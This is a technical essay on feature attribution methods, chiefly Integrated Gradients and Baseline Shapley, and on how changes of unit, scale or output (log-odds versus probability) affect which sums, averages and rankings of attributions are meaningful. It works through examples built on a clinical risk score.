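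IG violates demand monotonicity. An example is f = min(x₁, x₂), again with a baseline of (0, 0). At (5, 1), x₂ is the smaller variable all along the line from the baseline, so IG attributes the whole change of 1 to x₂. If we raise x₂ to 6, x₁ becomes the smaller variable all along the line, and IG gives 5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Raising x₂ has therefore lowered its attribution, although raising x₂ can never lower the minimum. Under baseline Shapley, the attribution of x₂ rises from 0.5 to 2.5.

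Sundararajan and Najmi also use the minimum at (5, 1), but they give Baseline Shapley's attributions as 2.5 and −1.5, which must be a slip. By their own formula, the minimum is 0 when either variable is at its baseline of 0, so each variable gets 0.5. Their numbers would result from deleting an absent variable from the minimum instead of setting it to 0.

### Proportionality when the units differ

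Proportionality makes sense if x₁ and x₂ are amounts of the same thing. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give the example of several people who put money into one investment. If the return depends only on the total dollars invested, each person should be paid in proportion to their stake. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems less natural at first for machine learning models.

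A sum of blood pressure and creatinine has no meaning, and the arbitrary choice of units determines whether a model depends only on such a sum. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the cubic example are both lengths in metres, and we switch to recording x₂ in centimetres. Its reading changes from 1 to 100, and the compensated model is (x₁ + x₂'/100)³, which is not a function of x₁ + x₂'. Dividing the 216 points in proportion to the readings 5 and 100 would give x₂ about 206 of them, whereas IG still gives it 36.

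Together with scale invariance, however, proportionality applies to far more than plain sums. Let the model be any smooth function g of a weighted sum:

f = g(w₁·x₁ + … + wₙ·xₙ)

We can choose each feature's unit so that an increase of one unit adds 1 to the sum, and set its zero at the baseline. In these units the model is a function of the plain sum of the features, with a baseline of zero, so proportionality applies. When we convert back to the original units, the attributions must be proportional to wᵢ·(xᵢ − rᵢ).

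In the risk score, these terms are 0.6 for pressure, 0.4 for creatinine and 0.6 for temperature. If a hospital applied a curved function to the score, for example to turn log-odds into a probability, IG would still attribute 37.5% of the change to pressure, 25% to creatinine and 37.5% to temperature.

A change of units turns a weighted sum of unlike features into a plain sum, so anyone who accepts scale invariance cannot restrict proportionality to features of the same kind. Someone who finds the 37.5% arbitrary therefore has to reject proportionality itself, and with it the case for IG over Baseline Shapley. Friedman and Moulin, and later Sun and Sundararajan, object instead that proportionality is not very natural because it covers only some of the possible problems.

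### Ordinality

Affine scale invariance covers the changes that an interval scale allows, but an ordinal scale, such as a pain rating, allows more. *Ordinal cost sharing* (Sprumont, 1998) proposed the corresponding axiom for cost sharing, ordinality, which requires shares to stay the same under essentially all increasing transformations of the measuring scales.

Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, present Sprumont's example. Let t₁ and t₂ be the distances from two places to a destination, and let the cost of travel be

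C = t₁ + √t₂ + t₁·√t₂

At (1, 1) the cost is 3. If we measure the second place by u = √t₂ instead of the distance t₂, the cost becomes t₁ + u + t₁·u. Since √1 = 1, even the readings are still (1, 1).

| Rule | Shares with t₂ | Shares with √t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley (IG) | 5/3 and 4/3 | 3/2 and 3/2 |
| Slope × amount, scaled to add up to 3 | 2 and 1 | 3/2 and 3/2 |
| Shapley–Shubik (Baseline Shapley) | 3/2 and 3/2 | 3/2 and 3/2 |

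The 5/3 is the average slope of the cost with respect to t₁ along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Where t₁ and t₂ both equal α, that slope is 1 + √α, which averages 5/3. If u = √t₂ is the measure instead, the slope along the straight line is 1 + α, which averages 3/2. The two lines pass through different journeys. Halfway along the first, t₂ is 0.5, but halfway along the second, √t₂ is 0.5, so t₂ is 0.25.

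Shapley–Shubik uses only the costs at the four corners, which are 0, 1, 1 and 3 on either scale. The proof that Baseline Shapley satisfies affine scale invariance works for any invertible T, not only a stretch and a shift, so Baseline Shapley is ordinal. Sprumont bases an axiomatic derivation of the Shapley–Shubik rule on this property.

Taking the logarithm of a feature can therefore change IG's attributions but not Baseline Shapley's. For IG to change, the feature must interact with another one. In the risk score nothing interacts, and IG gives creatinine 0.4 on both scales, whereas slope times difference gave 0.53 on the logarithmic scale. Now take an invented score with an interaction:

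0.01 · pressure · creatinine

The patient's score is 1.5 points above the baseline patient's. IG and Baseline Shapley both give 0.42 to pressure and 1.08 to creatinine. If the model takes the logarithm of creatinine as input instead, IG gives 0.41 and 1.09, and Baseline Shapley still gives 0.42 and 1.08. The effect is small because the logarithm is nearly straight between 1.0 and 1.8. For a patient in kidney failure with a creatinine of 10, switching to the logarithm would lower IG's attribution for pressure from 1.65 to 1.17.

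Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a more extreme example, the function (x₁ − r₁)¹⁰⁰ · (x₂ − r₂) with an input two units above the baseline in both features. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half of the total, which they call naive given the form of the function. IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101, in proportion to the powers, which they consider equitable. But if the data file held y = (x₁ − r₁)¹⁰⁰ instead of x₁, the model would be y · (x₂ − r₂), and IG would also give each feature half. The share of 100/101 is reasonable only if there is a reason to measure the first feature as x₁ rather than y.

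Equal steps in metres are equal lengths, but equal steps in a pain rating need not be equal differences in pain, so IG's attribution for the rating partly reflects how someone happened to number the levels. Baseline Shapley is the safer choice for such features. Its attributions can still change under a coding without an inverse, such as the age bands that Hwang, Bell and colleagues used to shrink an attribution. They can also change when a recoding mixes features. For example, if two blood pressure readings are replaced with their mean and difference, switching one of the new features between its baseline and actual values changes both readings.

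Conditional SHAP is ordinal when it conditions on exact values. Exact matches are rare for continuous features, so Sundararajan and Najmi also count patients as matching if they differ by less than 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation converts along with the unit, so switching from mg/dL to µmol/L doesn't change the matches or the attributions. Taking the logarithm of the feature can change both. On the raw scale, creatinine levels of 5 and 10 are five times as far apart as levels of 1 and 2, but on the logarithmic scale the two gaps are equal, so different patients can count as matching.

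### Why no additive method has everything

No additive method that satisfies the dummy axiom can satisfy both ordinality and average-cost pricing. Ordinality implies scale invariance. As already shown, the Aumann–Shapley rule is the only such method that satisfies both scale invariance and average-cost pricing, and Sprumont's example shows that this rule is not ordinal.

A rule can satisfy both axioms if it gives up additivity. Sprumont proposed such a rule for two parties, and Wang and Zhu extended it to any number. The rule first re-expresses every order on a new scale, chosen so that one more unit of any good costs 1 everywhere on the line from zero to the full order. Each party then pays an amount equal to its order on the new scale. In the travel example, each party pays 3/2, whichever measure we start from.

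The required scale does not always exist. Wang and Zhu prove that it exists and is unique if the slopes stay between two positive bounds and the second derivatives are small enough. If one good costs nothing, for example, no rescaling can turn its slope of 0 into 1. A ReLU network can have positive, negative or zero slopes, so the rule cannot be applied to networks without changes.

### The dispute over uniqueness

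If only one method satisfied a set of axioms, anyone who accepted the axioms would have to use that method. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom. A path method adds up the effects of small changes along a path from the baseline to the input, and integrated gradients (IG) is the path method that uses a straight line. For the proof, they cited a cost-sharing theorem by Friedman.

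Sundararajan and Najmi also claimed that IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and proportionality, and that Baseline Shapley is the only one that satisfies the same axioms with demand monotonicity in place of proportionality. Their proof uses affine scale invariance to turn every attribution problem into cost-sharing problems. They move each feature's zero point to the baseline and reverse the scale of any feature that lies below its baseline. They then write the model as the difference of two non-decreasing functions and apply the cost-sharing theorems to each.

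*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) objects that cost sharing has restrictions that attribution lacks. In cost sharing, costs never fall when someone orders more, and no share is negative. But a network's output can fall as a feature rises, and attributions can be negative, so the axioms allow methods that the cost-sharing theorems do not rule out.

The paper's counterexample to the first claim uses f = x₁·x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The route follows three sides of the unit square, with x₂ rising to 1, then x₁ rising to 1, then x₂ falling back to 0. This gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of −1. The method satisfies all four axioms, but no average over direct routes, on which each feature moves in only one direction, can give a negative attribution here. The counterexample is itself a path method with a detour, so it refutes the claim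 only for direct routes, the kind used in Friedman's theorem. The paper leaves open whether a method that uses no paths at all could satisfy the four axioms.

The paper challenges Sundararajan and Najmi's proof with the one-variable method f(r) − f(x), which is the change in the prediction with its sign reversed. This method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance but gives negative shares when costs rise. Sundararajan and Najmi could fairly exclude it, since they treat completeness as part of the problem's framing. Another example in the paper is harder to exclude because it satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance. It uses a path that goes once around the corners of the square and then along the diagonal. For x₁·x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), it gives −2/3 and 5/3. The proof's step from attributions to cost shares fails here because one share is negative.

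Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, fixes this. It requires that no attribution be negative if the prediction never falls on any direct route from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, affine scale invariance, completeness and proportionality. The theorem covers networks made of smooth layers and ReLU, wherever IG exists. IG does not exist for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), for example, because x₁ = x₂ all along the line and the partial derivatives are undefined there, whereas Baseline Shapley gives each variable 0.5.

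Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also fix the argument that symmetry singles out the straight line. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two interchangeable features with the same value and the same baseline. Lerma and Lucas had found that a method can satisfy this by taking the straight line only when two features match in this way, and another route otherwise. Adding affine scale invariance rules out such methods. By changing units and zero points, we can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input that differs from it in every feature into all ones, so the route between these two points determines the shape of all the others. Every pair of features matches between all zeros and all ones, so symmetry forces all the features to advance together, which makes the route a straight line. IG is therefore the only method using a single direct route that is both symmetric and independent of units.

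### What unit independence leaves open

An attribution method can satisfy affine scale invariance and still be wrong. The sign-reversed method f(r) − f(x) satisfies it, and so would a method that always returned zeros. Conditional SHAP's attributions also stay the same when the units are converted, but it can credit features that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and the model used only three of its ten features. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven, because they are correlated with features that the model does use or happen to pick out the same patients. If each of a patient's values is unique in the data, all ten features get equal attributions.

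The proofs also take the baseline as given. With a baseline pressure of 140 mmHg instead of 120, the patient's pressure gets 0.2 points instead of 0.6, and converting to kilopascals changes neither attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that fits the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could have the same age as the applicant, so that age gets zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

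A baseline computed as the mean of the data converts correctly between mg/dL and µmol/L, but not under a logarithm. Two patients with creatinine levels of 0.8 and 3.2 mg/dL have a mean of 2.0, while the mean of their logarithms corresponds to 1.6. Baseline Shapley is ordinal only if the user converts the old baseline. If the pipeline computes the mean after taking logarithms, the baseline represents a different patient. The median of an odd number of patients avoids this problem because an increasing transformation keeps the same patient in the middle.

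Unit independence also gives no reason to prefer 180 and 36 to 170 and 46, or the reverse. According to Sarpong and Commey, the question of which of two methods is correct is usually a question of which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that a single best method exists. The choice can depend on which artificial inputs the model handles sensibly. For a photograph with a black baseline, IG evaluates the model on darker versions of the whole picture, while Baseline Shapley evaluates it on pictures in which some pixels are black and the rest are unchanged. A classifier may never have seen anything like these partly blacked-out pictures, and its output for them may be a poor guide to how it treats real photographs.

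## Calculation: which sums, averages and rankings of attributions stay meaningful

A hospital may want to know how much of a risk score comes from the laboratory values together, or which feature matters most across all its patients. Answering these questions requires adding, averaging or ranking attributions, which is meaningful only if they are in the same units.

In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if replacing every scale with another acceptable version never changes whether it is true (*Aggregation functions for decision making*, 2009). For the risk score, "Creatinine has a larger slope than pressure" is true when creatinine is measured in mg/dL but false in µmol/L, so it fails this test. "Creatinine has a smaller IG attribution than pressure" is true in both units.

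The slope for creatinine is in points per mg/dL, while IG attributions and Shapley values are in points, the unit of the score. Attributions must share a unit before they can be meaningfully summed or ranked across features, but a shared unit is not enough. Gradient × input is also in points, yet it depends on the zero point of the temperature scale.

### Sums and shares

For the invented patient, the attributions of pressure, creatinine and temperature are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 points. The two bedside measurements, pressure and temperature, contribute 1.2 points together, whatever units the hospital uses. The sum of the three slopes, 0.82, is not meaningful because the slopes have different units.

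With Baseline Shapley, the sum of a group's attributions can differ from the attribution the group would get as a single feature. In a product of three features that all go from 0 to 1, each feature gets 1/3, so two of them get 2/3 in total. If those two always switch together, they count as one of two features and get 1/2. Neither number depends on the units, but they measure different things. IG moves all features together along its line, so it gives the pair 2/3 either way.

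Dividing by the total turns attributions into shares, which have no unit at all. But shares explode when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel. Here the patient's pressure and creatinine stay the same, with attributions of 0.6 and 0.4, and only the temperature falls:

| Temperature | Its attribution | Total | Pressure share | Creatinine share | Temperature share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
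| 39.0 °C | 0.60 | 1.60 | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 34.0 °C | −0.90 | 0.10 | 600% | 400% | −900% |
| 33.6 °C | −1.02 | −0.02 | −3,000% | −2,000% | 5,100% |

These percentages are the same in every unit, so they pass the test for meaningfulness, but nobody should rank patients by them.

A common remedy is to divide each absolute attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) does this with IG for a language model answering 120 factual questions. The words the model had already generated get 29% of the total, the question 25%, the system prompt 10% and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Such shares can't exceed 100%, but they depend on how the analyst groups the features. For the patient at 34 °C, creatinine's share is 0.4 out of 1.9, or 21%. If pressure and temperature form one group, their attributions partly cancel,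 leaving −0.3, and creatinine's share rises to 57%.

To get one ratio for many cases, it helps to sum the numerators and denominators separately before dividing. Nguyen measures how far the sum of IG's attributions is from the change in score it should equal by adding up the errors over all generated tokens and dividing by the sum of the absolute changes. A token whose score barely changed then has little influence on the result.

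### Averages over a dataset

Signed attributions can cancel when averaged, and they cancel completely if the model is linear and the baseline is the mean patient. For example, if one patient's creatinine is 0.6 mg/dL above the mean and another's is 0.6 mg/dL below it, their attributions of +0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, even though creatinine changed both scores.

Analysts therefore usually average absolute values. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derive that for a linear score with normally distributed features, the mean absolute attribution is about 0.8 · |w| · σ, where w is the feature's weight and σ its standard deviation. Switching creatinine to µmol/L divides w by 88.4 and multiplies σ by 88.4, so the average stays the same. The average does depend on the population, because the same weight gives a larger average where the feature varies more.

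Signed averages are still useful for comparing groups. If creatinine's attribution averages +0.2 points on one ward and −0.1 on another, the difference of 0.3 points is meaningful.

Some importance measures are defined directly for a whole population. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) divides the variance of a model's output among its inputs and shows that applying an invertible transformation, such as a logarithm, to individual inputs doesn't change their shares. For example, a patient's creatinine level and its logarithm carry the same information, so they explain the same amount of variance. The proof resembles the one for Baseline Shapley.

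With raw gradients, only averages within one feature are meaningful. The average slope for creatinine over all patients is meaningful, in points per mg/dL, but it can't be ranked against the average slope for pressure. If slopes are averaged across features, changing one feature's unit can even reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A has slopes of 0.02 for pressure and 0.5 for creatinine, and model B has slopes of 0.1 and 0.3. Model A has the larger average slope when creatinine is in mg/dL (0.26 to 0.20), but model B does when it is in µmol/L (0.052 to 0.013).

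The geometric mean avoids this, because a change of unit multiplies both models' means by the same factor. Model B has the larger geometric mean in either unit. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) makes the same point about index numbers, but warns that a meaningful comparison is not necessarily useful. The warning applies to slopes too, because a model that ignores one feature has a geometric mean of zero however strongly it responds to the others.

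The geometric mean also isn't meaningful for readings with an arbitrary zero point. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) gives an example in which the geometric mean temperature is higher in Paris than in Rome in Celsius (5.40 to 5.27) but lower in Fahrenheit (46.74 to 48.17). The ordinary mean is higher for Rome on both scales.

### Changing the output from log-odds to probability

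If the output's units change, so that f becomes a·f + b, IG and Shapley values are multiplied by a, and the constant b cancels in every difference. Rankings by absolute size and shares of the total stay the same. If a is negative, as when a lender explains the probability of repayment instead of default, every sign flips.

After a nonlinear change of the output, such as from log-odds to probability, we have to recalculate the attributions. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are 3 at the baseline, and three features A, B and C add +1.0, −0.9 and +2.0. The features don't interact on the log-odds scale, so these contributions are their attributions. To explain the probability instead, we convert the log-odds to a probability for each combination of features and apply the Baseline Shapley formula.

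The baseline probability is 0.953. Switching A first raises it to 0.982, a gain of 0.029. Switching B first lowers it to 0.891, a loss of 0.062. B has the larger effect because a probability of 0.953 has little room to rise and plenty of room to fall. The effects when a feature comes first, second after one of the others, or last combine as follows:

A: 0.029/3 + 0.066/6 + 0.004/6 + 0.010/3 ≈ 0.025

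B: −0.062/3 − 0.025/6 − 0.010/6 − 0.004/3 ≈ −0.028

| Feature | Log-odds | Probability, Baseline Shapley | Probability, IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.025 | +0.020 |
| B | −0.9 | −0.028 | −0.018 |
| C | +2.0 | +0.044 | +0.039 |
| Total | +2.1 | +0.041 | +0.041 |

A and B swap places by size under Baseline Shapley but not under IG, whose proportionality gives it an advantage for logistic regression.

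This advantage disappears when the log-odds are themselves nonlinear. At any single point, the slope of the probability is p·(1 − p) times the slope of the log-odds. This factor is the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks the features in the same order for both outputs. But the factor varies along IG's path. It is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and less than 0.05 at 0.953, so IG for the probability gives more weight to the part of the path where the probability is near 0.5, and a feature that acts mainly there moves up in the ranking.

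Nguyen measured how much the choice of score matters in a language model by applying IG to a generated token's logit (the raw score before the model converts all scores to probabilities), log-probability and probability. The Spearman correlation between the rankings of the prompt tokens was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The gradients of log-probability and probability are proportional at every point, so the disagreement between their rankings must come from the weighting along the path or from numerical error. Numerical error is a real possibility, since the sum of IG's attributions in this model differed from the change in score it should equal by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps.

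Switching from log-odds to probability can change the ranking of features for a dataset even if each person's ranking stays the same. Suppose we apply IG to a logistic regression, using a baseline with log-odds of 0. Creatinine adds 2 to one patient's log-odds and pressure adds nothing. For a second patient, pressure adds 4 and creatinine adds 1. Pressure has the larger average attribution in log-odds (2.0 versus 1.5), but creatinine has the larger average in probability (0.24 versus 0.20), because the second patient's large contributions mostly push a probability that is already near 1. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found a different order of important features in its log-odds and probability summaries of a tree model.

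Signs can change too, if the Shapley values average over a population instead of using one baseline. For example, two independent features that are both at their mean values each get zero attribution in log-odds, but positive attributions in probability if the average log-odds are above zero. This happens because the curve from log-odds to probability flattens towards 1, so uncertainty about a feature lowers the expected probability, and learning that the feature is average raises it again. With average log-odds of 1 and contributions that have standard deviations of 2 and 1, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give attributions of about +0.07 and +0.02. Baseline Shapley values can't change sign this way when the log-odds are a plain sum, because switching a feature from its baseline value to its actual value then moves the probability in the same direction as the log-odds.

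Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases to see how often the explanations disagree. They also explained the yes-or-no decision that results from applying a threshold to the log-odds. For average log-odds of 1 and the same two standard deviations:

| Outputs compared | Different sign | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Probability and decision | 16.8% | 5.2% |
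| Log-odds and decision | 23.9% | 10.8% |

When the standard deviations were a hundred times smaller, the log-odds and probability results almost never conflicted, because a short piece of the curve is nearly straight. These rates are for two independent normal features, so they illustrate the effect but don't predict its size in a real credit model.

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the user acts on. This is sound advice, but the decision is awkward to explain because its attributions jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants can get very different explanations. Software often lets users choose the output through a setting. For trees, SHAP's documentation lists "raw" output, which means log-odds for a two-class XGBoost model, and "probability" as options. A chart of SHAP values should therefore be labeled with the unit of the output.

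### Logits without a fixed zero

Classifiers with many classes add another difficulty because they turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged.

This matters most for methods whose attributions add up to the logit itself instead of a difference from a baseline. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that the language model GPT-2 can give its target token a raw logit of around −100, so layer-wise relevance propagation divides up this arbitrary offset. The paper instead uses the target's logit minus the average logit, or the difference between two logits.

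IG and Shapley values cancel a constant offset, but not one that varies with the input. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) adds an arbitrary function of the input to all the logits. The probabilities stay the same for every input, while the gradient of any single logit can become almost anything. For example, adding 0.5 · creatinine to every logit raises the patient's creatinine attribution by 0.4 points for each class without changing any prediction. Attributions for the probability, the log-probability or the difference between two logits don't change. Attributions for a single logit therefore need not describe anything the classifier does, although a single logit is a common choice of output in attribution studies and Sarpong and Commey's survey uses it in its general definition.

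### Several outputs, several models

Suppose a model predicts both the length of a hospital stay and its cost:

| Feature | Stay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 2 days | $300 |
| Creatinine | 0.5 days | $900 |

Averaging the numbers in each row ranks creatinine above pressure, 450 to 151. If cost is measured in thousands of dollars, pressure ranks first, 1.15 to 0.70. Comparing the two features requires an exchange rate between days and dollars, and pressure ranks first only if a day is worth more than $400. Dividing each attribution by the standard deviation of its output also sets a rate. If those deviations are 3 days and $2,000, a day counts as $667. Dividing by standard deviations doesn't justify that rate, though there may be other reasons to use it.

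Attributions from several models can be averaged without conversion if the models predict the same quantity in the same unit. IG and Shapley values are linear in the model, so with a common baseline, the average of the models' attributions equals the attribution for their average prediction. Averaging log-odds attributions therefore gives the attributions for an ensemble that averages log-odds, not one that averages probabilities.

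Attributions from different models also need matching units before they can be subtracted. *Delta-Audit* (2025) subtracts one model version's attributions from another's to explain what changed. It scores a class with the model's decision function if there is one and with log-odds otherwise. For two logistic regressions, both scores are log-odds. But a support vector machine's decision function is a margin with its own scale, so subtracting a random forest's log-odds attributions from the support vector machine's attributions would mix units.

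Attributions on different scales can be compared by their pattern alone. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) uses cosine similarity, which doesn't change when all the attributions are multiplied by the same positive factor, and Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on their order. Both measures can miss a change that matters. In the example with features A, B and C, the log-odds and probability attributions from Baseline Shapley have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a signed rank correlation of 1, although A and B swap places when ranked by absolute value.

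### Averaging ranks

Ranking the features separately for each output and then averaging the ranks removes the need for an exchange rate. Pressure ranks first for the length of stay and creatinine ranks first for the cost, so the two tie whatever currency the cost is in. This can help when there are many outputs and no agreed exchange rates, because an output with large numbers can't dominate the average.

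Ranking discards the size of the gaps between attributions, so a gap of 0.001 and a gap of 100 both count as one place. *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009) rules out the arithmetic mean when only order has meaning, but permits the median. Averaging ranks treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from ninth to tenth, but the ranks alone don't show that these steps are equal.

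Average ranks also depend on which other features are in the list. Suppose pressure ranks above creatinine for two outputs and below it for a third. If these are the only two features, pressure has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Suppose age and temperature are then added, and the attributions of pressure and creatinine stay the same. The new features come last for the first two outputs but fall between creatinine and pressure for the third. Pressure's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while creatinine's average stays at 1.67, so creatinine now has the better average rank.

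### When only the order of the outputs matters

Sometimes the choice of output scale is itself arbitrary. Dataset-level Shapley values divide a payoff, such as a model's accuracy when it has only some of the features, and there are many ways to score accuracy. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) explains a house-price model with two payoffs, the negative mean squared error and an exponential function of it. Both rank all subsets of features in the same order, but switching from the first to the second turns distance to employment centres from a minor feature into a leading one and makes the Shapley values of several features negative.

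She remedies this by fitting an increasing transformation of the payoff that makes the features' contributions as additive as possible. The resulting attributions barely differ between the two payoffs because the fit uses only the order of the payoffs. For the same reason, the attributions no longer divide the original error, so they don't suit someone who cares about error in squared dollars.

Sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertain inputs affect the output of a simulation, reached the same problem earlier. Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, uses the model

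Y = exp(X₁ + 2·X₂)

where the inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. A variance-based measure, the main effect, is the share of the output's variance that knowing one input explains on average. It is 0.012 for X₁ and 0.364 for X₂. For the logarithm of Y, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8. X₂ leads in both cases, but by a factor of about 31 in one and 4 in the other. Most of the variance of Y comes from the interaction of the two inputs, and taking the logarithm removes that interaction.

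Other measures compare the whole distribution of the output Y before and after someone learns an input's value. One takes half the area between the two density curves, and another takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. Both average the result over the input's possible values. An increasing transformation of Y can't change them, because "Y is at most 10" and "log Y is at most log 10" describe the same event.

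Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, use invariance to make estimation easier. Estimates that fail to converge on the original output can converge after a transformation. If the measure is invariant, the analyst can estimate it on the transformed scale and apply the result to the original one. For other measures, they warn, the transformed estimates "might lead to misleading deductions". Even when the exact measure is invariant, its estimates can still depend on the scale. In Plischke's example, a density estimator failed on the untransformed output.

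These measures, however, describe a population instead of one prediction, have no sign, and don't divide the output into parts that add up. A lender who must explain one rejection can't use them in place of IG or Shapley values.

### VARSHAP: attributing variance instead of output

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) extends variance-based explanation to single predictions. It adds random noise to one patient's feature values and measures how much the prediction varies. It then fixes the features one at a time at the patient's actual values and uses the Shapley formula to divide the reduction in variance among them.

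Gajewski and colleagues argue for using variance because of shift invariance, the requirement that adding a constant to every output should not change the features' relative importance. But ordinary SHAP already meets this requirement, since the constant cancels in every difference. Shift invariance does rule out using the raw expected output as a measure of spread.

To get from there to variance, they average some function d of the output's deviation from its mean. They require d(0) = 0, equal treatment of positive and negative deviations, and additivity for independent effects. With the normalisation d(1) = 1, only d(x) = x² remains. The absolute value, for example, is not additive. If two independent effects are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, each has a mean absolute value of 1, but their sum also has a mean absolute value of 1 instead of 2. Their mean squares do add up, 1 + 1 =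 2. The proof covers only averages of this form, so it does not exclude the interquartile range, and neither does shift invariance, because the interquartile range also ignores constant shifts.

A better reason for VARSHAP to use variance is that ordinary Shapley values would all be zero for a linear model. The noise is centred on the patient, so the average noisy prediction equals the actual prediction, whichever features are fixed. The variance of the noisy predictions is not zero, so it can still distinguish the features.

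For a linear model, the size of a feature's VARSHAP attribution is its squared weight times the variance of its noise. The noise variance is proportional to the feature's variance in the training data, so changing the feature's unit doesn't change the attribution. Suppose the standard deviations are 15 mmHg, 0.5 mg/dL and 0.7 °C, and the noise has the same spread. The risk score's attributions have sizes of 0.090, 0.063 and 0.044 for every patient, whether creatinine is 1 or 10 mg/dL. VARSHAP therefore measures how sensitive the score is to typical variation in each feature, not how much each value contributed to a particular patient's score.

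VARSHAP's results are also in squared output units. Converting a prediction from dollars to cents multiplies them by 10,000, and they can't be added to SHAP values or compared with them by size. Transforming the output nonlinearly or adding an offset that varies with the input still changes them, so VARSHAP doesn't solve the problem with single logits.

The researchers' own comparison on three datasets ranked eight entries, three of which were versions of VARSHAP. The best VARSHAP versions had an average rank of 3.39, against 3.74 for the better version of KernelSHAP. VARSHAP's clearest lead was on measures of simplicity, such as how few features hold most of the attribution. Squaring may explain part of that lead, since it changes the shares of contributions of 2 and 1 from 67% and 33% to 80% and 20%.

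### Which operations are allowed

| Operation | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Add or rank IG or Shapley values for one output | Meaningful | Convert the baseline with the inputs |
| Take shares of the total | Meaningful | Unstable when the total is near zero |
| Take shares of the absolute total | Meaningful | Depends on how features are grouped |
| Average absolute IG or Shapley values over a dataset | Meaningful | Name the population and the output unit |
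| Average one feature's slope over a dataset | Meaningful | Give the slope's unit |
| Average attributions over models with the same output unit | Meaningful | Use the same baseline for all models |
| Compare distributions of the output with and without an input | Meaningful | Also under increasing changes of the output |
| Add or rank slopes of features in different units | Meaningful with an exchange rate | State a step size for each feature |
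| Average attributions over outputs in different units | Meaningful with an exchange rate | State the rate between the outputs |
| Subtract attributions of models with different kinds of score | Meaningful with an exchange rate | Convert both models to one score first |
| Average ranks over outputs | Meaningful with an exchange rate | Treats every step in rank as equal and depends on the list of features |
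| Add or rank gradient × input when a zero point is arbitrary | Not meaningful | Use differences from a baseline |
| Compare sizes of log-odds and probability attributions | Not meaningful | Recompute both for one output |
| Read a single softmax logit's attributions as explaining a probability | Not meaningful | Use a logit difference, log-probability or probability |

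## Statistical practice: putting features on a common scale

To rank slopes across features, we have to decide how much of one feature counts as equivalent to a given amount of another, such as 25 mmHg of blood pressure to 1 mg/dL of creatinine. An analyst can make this choice after computing the slopes, but several popular explanation methods require it beforehand because they measure the distance between patients or add noise of a certain size to a patient's values.

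*Neural Network FAQ, part 2 of 7* (Sarle, 1997), a newsgroup guide, describes the same difference between two kinds of neural network. A multilayer perceptron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so changing the weights can undo any rescaling. A radial basis function network computes distances between cases, so an input that runs from 0 to 1,000,000 affects the distance far more than one that runs from 0 to 1. Sarle advises scaling the inputs so that their variability reflects their importance, or at least is not inversely related to it.

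IG and Baseline Shapley are like the perceptron in this respect, since adjusting the model to compensate for a new unit cancels the unit's effect. An explanation method that uses a distance is like the radial basis function network. Sarle's advice is circular for such a method, because the user would need to know how important the features are before setting up the method that measures their importance.

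### Methods with a distance or a noise level inside

**LIME** generates artificial patients, weights each one by its closeness to the real patient, and fits a linear model to the black box's predictions for them. The weight comes from a kernel, a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance d grows:

weight = exp(−d² / (2·k²))

In LIME's Python package, the default kernel width k for tabular data is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 1.30 for three features. If the distance d were computed from raw readings, an artificial patient who differed only in creatinine, by 0.4 mg/dL, would get a weight of 0.95. In µmol/L the same difference is 35.4, and the weight would be less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

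The package prevents this by dividing each numeric feature by its standard deviation in the training data before computing distances. A difference of one standard deviation in one feature then gets a weight of 0.74 in any unit. By default, the package also sorts the training values of each feature into quarters and records only whether an artificial patient falls into the same quarter as the real one. Taking logarithms moves hardly anyone into a different quarter, so distances based on the quarters barely depend on the measuring scale, although the values that LIME draws within each quarter can still depend on it.

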